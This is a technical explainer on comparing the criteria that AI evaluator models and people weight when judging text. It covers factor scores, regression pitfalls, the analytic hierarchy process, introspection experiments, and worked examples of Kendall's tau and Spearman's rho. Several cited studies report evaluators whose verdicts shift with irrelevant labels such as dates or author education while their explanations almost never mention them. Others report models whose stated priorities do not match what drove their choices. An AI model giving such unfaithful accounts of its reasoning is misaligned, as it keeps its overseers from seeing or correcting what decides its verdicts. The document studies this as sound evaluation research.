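| Off-focus facts | 0.050 | −0.005 | 0.144 | −0.034 |
| Unsupported facts | −0.037 | −0.106 | −0.053 | 0.058 |
| Fluency | −0.072 | −0.033 | 0.051 | −0.012 |
| New words | −0.167 | −0.213 | −0.041 | 0.508 |

Ten factors make 45 pairs, so every tau between a model's order and the human one has to be a multiple of 1/45, and one reversed pair lowers it by 2/45, or about 0.044. The results for summaries were:

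| Model | Tau, judging | Pairs reversed | Tau, writing | Same verdict as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.822 | 4 | 0.156 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.778 | 5 | 0.289 | 72.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.733 | 6 | 0.111 | 70.5% |
| Tulu 2.5 (70B reward model) | 0.644 | 8 | 0.111 | 52.0% |
| Tulu 2.5 (13B reward model) | 0.511 | 11 | −0.156 | 51.6% |
| Mixtral | 0.244 | 17 | 0.200 | 52.6% |

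GPT-4o's rho as an evaluator was 0.939. Its tau is higher than Gemini's because of a single pair of factors, far too little to call one model better aligned than the other. One of GPT-4o's four reversals is also hardly a disagreement, since it ranked formality above intent when people's scores for the two differ by only 0.002.

Mixtral and the Tulu model with the smaller reward model agreed with human verdicts almost equally often (0.526 and 0.516), but their taus were 0.244 and 0.511. Counting matching verdicts can't detect this difference. The results were similar on the forum for academics, where agreement was higher. Four models matched human verdicts 84.4% or 84.5% of the time, but their taus ranged from 0.556 to 0.722. With nine factors, that range is equivalent to reversing the order of three pairs of factors.

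Small errors in Mixtral's factor scores could rearrange much of its order of criteria, because most of the scores are close to zero and four lie between 0.038 and 0.055. The near-equal agreement of Mixtral and Tulu with human verdicts may also be unreliable. In a follow-up experiment on 200 pairs of summaries, Mixtral matched human verdicts 65.1% of the time before the researchers changed anything, compared with 52.9% for Tulu.

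That follow-up tested whether knowing the order helps. The researchers added a sentence to each evaluator's instructions about a factor it weighted more than people did. Tulu's agreement rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, and Mixtral's from 65.1% to 66.4%. A sentence about a randomly chosen factor had almost no effect. Tulu's gain is worth following up, but it amounts to about ten pairs, and Mixtral's to about three.

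PROFILE sorts criteria by signed score, so its order is not quite an order of importance. New words come last in the human list, at −0.167, although they affected people's choices more than off-focus facts, at 0.050. Sorting by absolute value gives a tau of 0.778 for GPT-4o, 0.244 for the Tulu model and −0.022 for Mixtral. The three models stay in the same order, but two of the values fall a long way. Sorting by absolute value also has a flaw, because it would count a preference for new words and a dislike of them as agreement.

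GPT-4o was one of the evaluators in this study, and it also measured six of the ten factors for summaries, including the two that mattered most to people. If it consistently misjudges formality, the same mistake may affect both the measurements and its verdicts, which would raise its score for formality. This can't fully explain its high scores, because Gemini and LLaMA also scored 0.677 and 0.722 on formality as evaluators. But the possible shared error makes GPT-4o's small lead even less meaningful.

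As a writer, GPT-4o gave higher scores to longer summaries almost without exception (0.976), whereas people had only a mild preference for length (0.257). Part of the seemingly large gap in tau between judging and writing may come from how the researchers counted ties. They dropped pairs in which both texts had the same amount of a factor when they analyzed verdicts, but kept those pairs in the denominator for writing. Suppose only 4 of 100 pairs differ in intent, and the preferred text matches the source better in 3 of the 4. The score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 if ties are dropped and (3 − 1)/100 = 0.02 if they are kept. Intent was a yes-or-no measurement, so pairs must often tie on it, while two summaries rarely have exactly the same length. The rule for writing therefore pushes intent down the order and leaves length near the top, whatever the model prefers.

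A later version, *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reports the same broad gap, in which models align poorly with humans when writing and strongly when judging. It adds fine-tuning as a way to use a model's judgments to improve its writing.

### Learning the whole function

PROFILE gives each criterion one score. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) instead estimates the full mapping from criterion scores to an overall score. It assumes only that raising a criterion never lowers the overall score. Its algorithm looks for the best function of this kind, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum, and chooses the size of the penalty using held-out data. The algorithm does about as well as linear regression when the true function is a weighted sum, and with enough data it can learn the true function even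 when it isn't.

They applied it to reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and then give an overall rating. For the 2024 conference, the researchers had about 27,800 reviews of the same papers each from people, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The average squared difference from the human function was 0.971 for GPT-4o and 5.157 for Llama, or typical gaps of about 1 and 2.3 points on a ten-point scale.

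These gaps don't necessarily mean that the criteria are ordered differently. A reviewer that weighed the criteria exactly as people do but rated every paper two points higher would have an average squared difference of 4. The shapes of the functions are more informative. Human ratings rose roughly in a straight line as presentation improved. GPT-4o's ratings rose by less and less when the other two scores were 2, and by more and more when they were 3, but it used too narrow a range of scores for this to be certain.

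GPT-4o was also much more consistent than people. The best possible function of the three scores left an average squared error of 1.251 for human reviewers, 1.139 for Llama and 0.321 for GPT-4o. The human reviews come from thousands of people with different priorities, so a single "human order" describes few reviewers well.

Kitch and Shah ranked the criteria by their Shapley values for the 75,859 reviews of the 2026 conference. A criterion's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much it improves predictions of the overall rating when added to each possible combination of the other criteria. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation.

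But the value of a criterion depended heavily on the paper's other scores. One extra point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. The algorithm also set the penalty for departing from a weighted sum to zero, and the pure weighted sum made the worst predictions of all the versions tested. If AI evaluators behave the same way, a list such as ABCDE can at best describe their average priorities.

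### Finding criteria nobody thought of

All these studies begin with a list of criteria, so they can't find a preference that isn't on it. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) derived the criteria from the data. They turned each response in 27,734 pairs into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other within each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents its input with a few active features, reduced these differences to 32 features. GPT-5.1 generated a description of each feature from five strong examples, and a second model tested each description on 100 more, with 18 descriptions passing.

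For people and for three AI evaluators (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), the researchers estimated how much more often a response wins when it has more of a given feature than its rival, controlling for the difference in length. Responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty won more often with all three evaluators but less often with people. Responses that talked about personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy won less often with everyone, but the drop was at least seven percentage points smaller with people. Responses that fulfilled harmful requests instead of refusing did about six percentage points worse with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people.

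The evaluators agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time, so they share some preferences that people lack. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three evaluators were biased towards long responses and a fourth, Skywork, was not. It warns that accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide such differences.

The discovered features explain only a small part of the verdicts. They predicted the evaluators' choices with scores of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Networks trained directly on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of their 32 features had a description that passed the test. The researchers also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, so their results can't show where the evaluators rank accuracy.

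Wedgwood and colleagues found much larger differences on two Reddit forums, one for academics and one for legal advice. GPT-5.1 favored longer and more formal academic advice than people did, and favored legal advice that recommended lawsuits or surveillance equipment less than people did. But it agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Oh and colleagues had found 81.9% agreement for GPT-4o on the academic forum. Mislabeling the rejected responses as the human choices would produce a figure like 30%, so researchers should rule out that error before relying on these differences.

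### When the order misleads

Criteria that usually favour the same answer are hard to separate. Suppose an evaluator looks only at accuracy, and the more accurate answer is also the clearer one in 80 of 100 pairs. Clarity then gets a factor score of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, even though the evaluator ignores it. This problem could affect PROFILE's order. Longer summaries in its data contained more facts, and summaries with more facts covered more of the source, so people may care about only one of these three factors. The three are neighbours in the human order, and two of GPT-4o's four reversals are among them.

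Regression handles this example better. With both criteria in the model, the 20 pairs in which they conflict would show that accuracy decides the verdict. Without such pairs, no regression could tell the two criteria apart. Long lists of criteria make this problem worse. The 87 qualities that Cao and colleagues used include depth, detail level, elaboration, informativeness and verbosity. A preference for thorough answers could be spread over all five, so that each looks less important than a quality listed only once.

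Regression can also go wrong when the criteria are completely uncorrelated. Kitch and Shah prove that an unbalanced sample can reverse the order of two criteria. Imagine an evaluator that approves an answer only if it's both accurate and clear, and so treats the two criteria alike. It judges these 100 answers:

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 40, all approved | 40, all rejected |
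| **Inaccurate** | 10, all rejected | 10, all rejected |

Linear regression gives clarity a weight of 0.8 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. (Without a constant term, as in the proof, the weights are 0.67 and 0.17.) Clarity gets more weight because most of the answers are accurate, so a clear answer usually has the accuracy it also needs, while an accurate answer is unclear half the time. If the evaluator instead gives accurate but unclear answers a score of 0.1 rather than 0, it values accuracy slightly more than clarity, but the regression still gives clarity the larger weight, 0.72 against 0.55.

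Weights also depend on the scale of each criterion. If clarity runs from 1 to 10 with a weight of 0.3, and accuracy is 0 or 1 with a weight of 1.5, accuracy looks five times as important. But going from the least to the most clear answer adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to the score, more than the 1.5 that accuracy can add. Recording only which answer is better on each criterion, as Cao and colleagues did, puts all the criteria on one scale. However, a misspelt drug name and a fatal dose then count as equally large differences in accuracy.

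Another common remedy is to multiply each weight by the criterion's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the sample. If the standard deviation of clarity is 2, clarity's adjusted weight is 0.6. The adjusted weight of accuracy is 0.75 if half the answers are accurate, but only 0.33 if 95% are. The same evaluator would rank accuracy above clarity in the first sample and below it in the second.

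A criterion that hardly varies can therefore look unimportant even if the evaluator would reject any answer that failed on it. *Style Outweighs Substance* probably contains an example. Its evaluators gave an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria. The researchers correlated models' overall scores with the models' scores on each criterion, averaging over four evaluators. The correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

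Safety ranks fourth, but most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could explain little of why one model scored higher than another. The near-perfect correlation for style also doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. The same evaluators gave both the style scores and the overall scores, and an evaluator that already prefers an answer may rate its style higher as a result.

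## Asking an evaluator for its order and checking the answer

Asking an evaluator for its order of criteria takes one question, while inferring the order from its verdicts can take thousands of comparisons. The answer is useful only if small changes to the question don't alter it and it describes how the evaluator actually reaches its verdicts.

### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the evaluator to rank the five criteria. A reply such as ABCDE can be compared directly with the human order, but it doesn't show how much more one criterion matters than the next. An evaluator that gives almost all the weight to accuracy can give the same ranking as one that weights all five criteria nearly equally.

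Asking for weights that add up to 100 lets the evaluator show how much the criteria differ in importance and allows ties. Weights of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 put the first criterion well ahead and the last two level. Because the total is fixed, the evaluator can raise one weight only by lowering another, which separate ratings don't require. But the weights look more precise than they are. An evaluator that gives accuracy 40 and completeness 25 won't necessarily treat accuracy as 1.6 times as important.

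The *analytic hierarchy process*, a decision-making method devised by Thomas Saaty, builds the weights from pairwise comparisons. For each pair, the evaluator says how many times as important one criterion is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose it replies that accuracy (A) is twice as important as completeness (B), that B is three times as important as clarity (D), and that A is four times as important as D:

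| | A | B | D | Cube root of row product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| **D** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Each entry compares the row's criterion with the column's, so the entries below the diagonal are reciprocals of those above it. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. With three criteria, you can get the same weights by multiplying the entries in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three.

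The three replies don't quite fit together. If A is twice B and B is three times D, A should be six times D. The largest eigenvalue, λ, measures the misfit. It equals the number of criteria, n, when all the replies fit, and is larger when they don't. Here it is 3.018, which gives

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.018 / 2 = 0.009

Dividing this by the average index for random matrices of the same size, usually taken as 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016. The usual upper limit is 0.1, according to *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026). *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) allows 0.15.

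If the evaluator had instead called D twice as important as A, its replies would be circular. The method would still produce weights of 0.38 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.29 for D, ranking B first even though the evaluator had called A twice as important as B. The consistency ratio would be 0.63, which shows that the replies conflict.

He and colleagues repair such matrices automatically. Their program replaces the worst-fitting entries with values implied by the others, and asks for new comparisons if that fails. This is reasonable for getting better verdicts, but someone measuring a stated order should record the inconsistency instead, because a repaired matrix no longer contains only the evaluator's replies.

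A low ratio shows that the replies agree with one another, but they can still be false. In Bang and colleagues' system, a program fills in the matrix from data on how well each criterion separates two groups of texts. The entries are consistent by design, even when the data are poor.

He et al. tested the method on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. A version that allows for uncertain comparisons raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 69.83% to 75.35%. The strongest evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B, did slightly better by scoring answers directly (87.38%) than with any structured version (85.47% to 87.19%). The stated weights affect the structured verdicts because a formula combines them with the evaluator's assessments, but the same model may use different weights when it scores answers directly.

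### Does the answer stay the same?

A good stability test changes one thing at a time. Researchers can first repeat the same prompt to measure random variation. They should use the model's normal temperature (the setting that controls randomness), because most of this variation disappears at a temperature of zero. They can then reword the question and, in a separate test, reorder the criteria. For a list of five criteria, the five rotations (ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD) put each criterion in each position once.

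Repeating identical prompts can be misleading on its own, because an evaluator that copied the order of the list it saw would agree with itself perfectly, with a tau of 1. Its average tau across the five rotations would be 0.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models' stated priorities are stable and true. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options described by four attributes, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In one method, the model chose an option and named the most important attribute in the same reply. In the other, the model started a fresh conversation and scored how decisive each attribute was, without choosing an option.

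Each problem appeared in four versions, combining two attribute orders with two option orders, and the researchers sampled each version three times. Two replies to the same problem named the same attribute 62.4% of the time. The scoring method was more stable, ranking the same attribute first 68.7% of the time, but it was no more accurate. For both methods, the most common answer matched the attribute that best explained the model's choices in about 57% of problems.

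The timing of the question also matters. If the evaluator states its order before the verdict, it may follow that order more closely than it otherwise would, because the order is now part of the text it works from. When asked afterwards, it can pick reasons that suit the verdict. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models asked why they had left an item out of a list often gave reasons unrelated to the one the researchers had planted in the models' reasoning.

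A separate conversation avoids both problems, but the reply then describes how the evaluator expects to judge, not how it reached a particular verdict. All three timings are worth trying on the same answers. If the verdicts change when the evaluator states its order first, asking for the order has changed the judging it was meant to measure.

### Do models know their own weights?

To check a model's stated order, researchers need a good measure of its real one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random new preferences and then asked about them. They created 100 decision contexts, each with a character and a kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. The options in each context differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each attribute had a random weight between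 −100 and 100, and a negative weight meant the character wanted less of it.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, in examples that never mentioned the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression on those choices to estimate the weights it was using. These correlated with the intended weights at r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

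Next, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They made each request in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights. They averaged ten reports per context. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models without fine-tuning correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

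Training the models on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the contexts, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. In 100 new contexts, where the models had only their own estimates of what a character would like, the same kind of training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This second result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights were no longer random, so common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer could guide both the choices and the reports.

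All these figures may understate how accurate the reports are, because fifty choices give only a noisy estimate of five weights, and noise lowers correlations.

Accurate reports also don't prove that a model can observe its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have instilled a matching self-description along with the preferences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call for stricter tests of introspection in general. In one earlier experiment, models had seemed to read their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input performed equally well. An accurate stored self-description is enough to predict an evaluator's verdicts, but it wouldn't help identify a verdict where the evaluator departed from its usual priorities.

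### What the correlation hides

Each correlation in *Self-Interpretability* pools 500 points, five attributes from each of 100 contexts. A ranking test checks whether the five attributes within a context are in the right order, and a pooled correlation can be high even when they aren't.

Suppose a model reported 50 for every attribute the character wanted more of and −50 for every attribute it wanted less of. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, these reports would correlate with them at r = 0.87, higher than any result in the study. But the reports would not show which attribute matters most, because importance, as with PROFILE's factor scores, depends on the size of a weight and not its sign.

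Differences in average weight between contexts can also raise the correlation. A model that gave all five attributes the average weight for each context would have an expected correlation of about 0.45 without ranking the attributes at all.

A correlation can be roughly converted into the share of attribute pairs ranked correctly by assuming that actual and reported weights follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with the same correlation in every context. An r of 0.54 would then mean that 68% of pairs are in the right order by signed weight but only 57% are in the right order of importance, where guessing gives 50%. An r of 0.75 would mean 77% and 65%. The real shares could be higher or lower, and anyone could count them because the data are public.

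The difference is especially relevant to AI evaluators. We can assume that an evaluator counts accuracy in an answer's favor, but we don't know how much.

### Later tests

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with newer open models, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. They calculated a correlation within each context and then averaged the results, which removes differences between contexts but still mixes sign and size.

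Early in its fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B made choices that followed the intended weights with an average correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in the same run, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it on reports. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model's good choices therefore don't show whether its stated weights can be trusted.

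Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for a sign of accurate reporting. They compared the parts of the fine-tuned weights that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for reporting. These parts overlapped more on average in models that reported accurately (0.34) than in models that didn't (0.08), but the two groups' scores weren't separate enough to certify that any one model reports accurately.

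Freedman and Toni studied preferences that the models already had. A logistic regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the one the regression picked out only 61.0% of the time. The regression's wrong predictions lower the second figure, because in those cases it picked an attribute that favoured the wrong option, while the model would normally name one that favoured the option it had chosen. If the two never matched in those cases, they matched in about 76% of the cases where the regression predicted the choice correctly.

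Some of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were nearly tied. When the researchers instead looked for the attribute that best explained the model's actual choice, the mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11.0% where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases where the regression and the model disagreed about the top attribute, and removed each of the two attributes from the description in turn. Removing the regression's pick changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore better at identifying what influenced the choice, though the named attributes clearly had some influence too. None of this tests the lower places in the order, because the models only had to identify the top attribute.

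### Influences that are not on the list

All these experiments told the models which attributes to consider. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested influences that an evaluator should ignore. They gave six evaluators 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, and attached a made-up label to each text, for example dating one text in a pair to 2025 and the other to 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts, and checked whether the evaluators' explanations mentioned the labels.

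The paper defines the verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables report something slightly different: how much more often the evaluator picks the first text with one label than with the other. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so it can understate how many verdicts changed. The acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. These are the results for creative writing:

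| Evaluator | Shift towards 2025 | Mentions date | Shift towards "educated" author | Mentions education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 0% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 1% | 19% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31% | 0% | 35% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29% | 5% | 74% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | 0% | 65% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14% | 0% | 46% | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's date result is the clearest, because the label often decided which story won and no explanation mentioned it. For evaluators with small shifts, a low rate of mentions is weaker evidence against them, because it covers all the explanations, including many for verdicts that the label hadn't affected.

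Mentioning a label doesn't prove that the label influenced the choice either. On factual answers, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. All six evaluators date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

A rank correlation can't detect this kind of influence, because a criterion missing from both lists adds no pairs to the calculation. Suppose an evaluator's stated order is ABCDE, and it follows that order whenever two answers have the same date, but a more recent date outweighs all five criteria. Tau between its stated and revealed orders on A to E is 1. With date added to the list as R, the revealed order is RABCDE. If the stated order puts R last (ABCDER), five of the 15 pairs are reversed, and tau falls to (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

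Researchers can therefore add suspected influences, such as length, position and authorship, to the list of criteria. Freedman and Toni similarly replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. The irrelevant attribute almost never appeared in the models' answers, and it was rarely the main influence in the regression. These results are reassuring about packaging, but the method can't detect influences that researchers haven't thought to list.

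### Explanations that change while the verdict stays the same

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked whether labels also change explanations. In most of their experiments, a model wrote two equivalent summaries of the same document. Five evaluators compared the summaries without labels, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older method, with those labels swapped, and with an uninformative badge. Since only the labels changed, they must have caused any systematic change in the verdicts or explanations.

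The paper reports that explanations changed substantially even when the verdict didn't. The average distance between them was about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. These values are hard to believe because unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by the paper's formula, so two explanations of the same verdict would have to be less alike than that. It is plausible that the explanations changed, but the size of the change needs checking.

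The researchers also measured how often an explanation sounded more like the description of the favoured label than the description of the other label. Mistral-7B had the highest score, at about 0.43. Explanations that were no closer to one description than the other might score around 0.5, so without the same measurement for unlabelled summaries, this isn't good evidence that the labels shaped the wording.

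In another test, evaluators judged the summaries with swapped labels and then learned the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when they had given only a verdict and an explanation. They changed only 5% to 22% when they had first written notes with quoted evidence and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Settling on the evidence before the verdict therefore looks promising, but this procedure also produced many more ties. The study also had no control in which evaluators reconsidered without new information, so some of the reversals may have come from being asked again.

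The paper tested small evaluators from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and gives no confidence intervals, so its design is more useful than its numbers. Researchers could ask an evaluator to state its order with and without labels, keep the cases where the verdict stayed the same, and calculate tau between the two orders. A low value would mean that the labels had changed the stated order without changing the verdict.

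### True reasons that are incomplete

An explanation can also mislead by giving a true reason and leaving out others. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested this with 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models explained why a request, such as an application for public housing, was denied under a set of rules. A program could work out exactly which facts had caused the denial, so it could serve as an oracle, a source that always gives the right answer.

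In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone disqualified it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that followed it could reduce its assets, reapply and be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited could reverse the decision. When a denial had several reasons, the share of useful explanations ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. The five frontier models reached 92% to 99%, but averaged 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the share by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that started below 90%.

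Using another model to check the explanations worked well only with the right question and a strong enough evaluator. Three evaluators rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67% on the same question.

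The models in this study explained a decision made by written rules, which they could usually see, so the results don't measure insight into their own verdicts. But the same gap can arise when an evaluator explains itself. Suppose it rejects the short answer about ibuprofen and cites accuracy. Accuracy may be a real reason, but the evaluator might also have rejected a corrected version for leaving out the pharmacist. Ranking accuracy first wouldn't reveal this, because an order doesn't show which faults are enough on their own for a rejection. Researchers can find out by correcting only the fault the evaluator named and asking for a new verdict.

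## Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho on short lists

Once researchers have two complete orders of the same criteria, one from human rationales and one from an evaluator, they need a number for how well the orders agree. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both provide one. Much of the usual advice about them assumes dozens or hundreds of ranked items, and some of it is wrong for lists of three to ten. (Lists with ties need a variant such as tau-b.)

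Rho is the older of the two. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*, by applying Karl Pearson's ordinary correlation to ranks. This let him study qualities that people can put in order but can't measure. According to Hauke and Kossowski's *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients* (2011), his first formula wrongly used medians instead of means, and he corrected it in later work.

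In *A new measure of rank correlation*, Kendall (1938) proposed tau as a coefficient that is easy to calculate and has "a natural interpretation". He also worked out how often each value of tau occurs when one ranking is compared with all possible rankings, which a test on a short list requires.

### Computing both by hand

The order BADCE, from an earlier example, reverses two of the ten pairs in the human order ABCDE (the discordant pairs, AB and CD) and keeps the other eight (the concordant pairs), so

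tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

You can count the discordant pairs without writing out every pair. For each criterion in the evaluator's list, you count how many later criteria rank above it in the human list. In CABDE, A and B come after C but rank above it in the human list, and the other letters add no discordant pairs. The total is again two, so tau is 0.6.

For rho, write down each criterion's rank in both lists, square the differences and add them up:

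| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Rank in BADCE | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Squared difference from human rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Rank in CABDE | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | |
| Squared difference from human rank | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With n criteria and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

For five criteria the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. BADCE therefore has a rho of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and CABDE has a rho of 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

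This formula is a shortcut for the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The ranks 1 to 5 have a mean of 3. The human ranks differ from it by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the ranks in BADCE differ from it by −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Each list's squared deviations add up to 10, so the correlation is 8/10, which is again 0.8.

Tau is the same for both evaluators because, as Hauke and Kossowski explain, it depends only on the smallest number of neighbour swaps that turns one list into the other. Both orders need two swaps: BADCE needs one at each of two places, while in CABDE, C moves past A and then past B.

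Rho differs between the two orders because it squares the distances. In BADCE, four criteria are one place out. In CABDE, one criterion is two places out and two are one place out. The distances add up to four in both orders, but their squares add up to four in BADCE and six in CABDE. Spearman also proposed a "footrule" that adds up the distances without squaring them. The footrule is 0.5 for both orders by the formula in *Spearman rho metric*, from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

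### What the values mean

Tau has a simple interpretation. Pick two criteria at random. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, points out that tau is the probability that both lists put them in the same order minus the probability that they don't. It follows that

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

A tau of 0.6 means that the lists agree on 80% of pairs, not 60%, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half. A negative tau means that they disagree on more pairs than they agree on.

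Rho is harder to interpret than tau. Since it is a Pearson correlation between ranks, its square is the share of variance in one set of ranks that the other accounts for. For BADCE that share is 64%, but it's hard to say what this means for a patient reading an answer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an interpretation in terms of probabilities, but it involves three observations at a time and a factor of three.

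The reading of rho closest to that of tau is a weighted share of pairs. Each pair's weight is the number of places separating its two criteria in the human list, so AB counts 1 and AE counts 4. The ten weights add up to 20, and (1 + rho)/2 is the share of this total that belongs to pairs in the same order in both lists. BADCE reverses AB and CD, which weigh 1 each, and keeps 18/20 = 0.9. CABDE reverses AC, which weighs 2, and BC, which weighs 1, and keeps 17/20 = 0.85. Rho therefore counts a reversal more heavily the further apart people placed the two criteria, while tau counts every reversal equally.

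### When tau and rho disagree about which evaluator is better

Suppose researchers add three criteria, F, G and H, and the human order is ABCDEFGH. One evaluator swaps each pair of neighbours, and another gets everything right except that it moves D up three places:

| Evaluator's order | Reversed pairs (of 28) | Sum of squared differences | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADCFEHG | 4 | 8 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
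| DABCEFGH | 3 | 12 | 0.786 | 0.857 |

The second evaluator is closer to the human order by tau because it reverses fewer pairs. The first is closer by rho because the second makes the only large error, putting the fourth criterion first.

Tau and rho can rank two evaluators in opposite ways with as few as five criteria. If the human order is ABCDE, an evaluator that ranks them DABCE has a tau of 0.4 and a rho of 0.4, while one that ranks them CBAED has a tau of 0.2 and a rho of 0.5. With three or four criteria, tau and rho never rank two evaluators in opposite ways, although rho can separate some that tau ties.

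The two measures can also differ greatly on a single order. BCDEA keeps four of the criteria in the human sequence and puts accuracy last. It has the same tau as CBAED, 0.2, but its rho is 0, while CBAED's is 0.5. An evaluator that puts accuracy last is probably the more dangerous of the two for the patient asking about ibuprofen, and only its rho is lower.

### Every possible value on three, four and five criteria

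Three criteria have only six possible orders, and tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1. Reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 1/3. A list with p pairs allows p + 1 values of tau, so four criteria allow seven values and five allow eleven.

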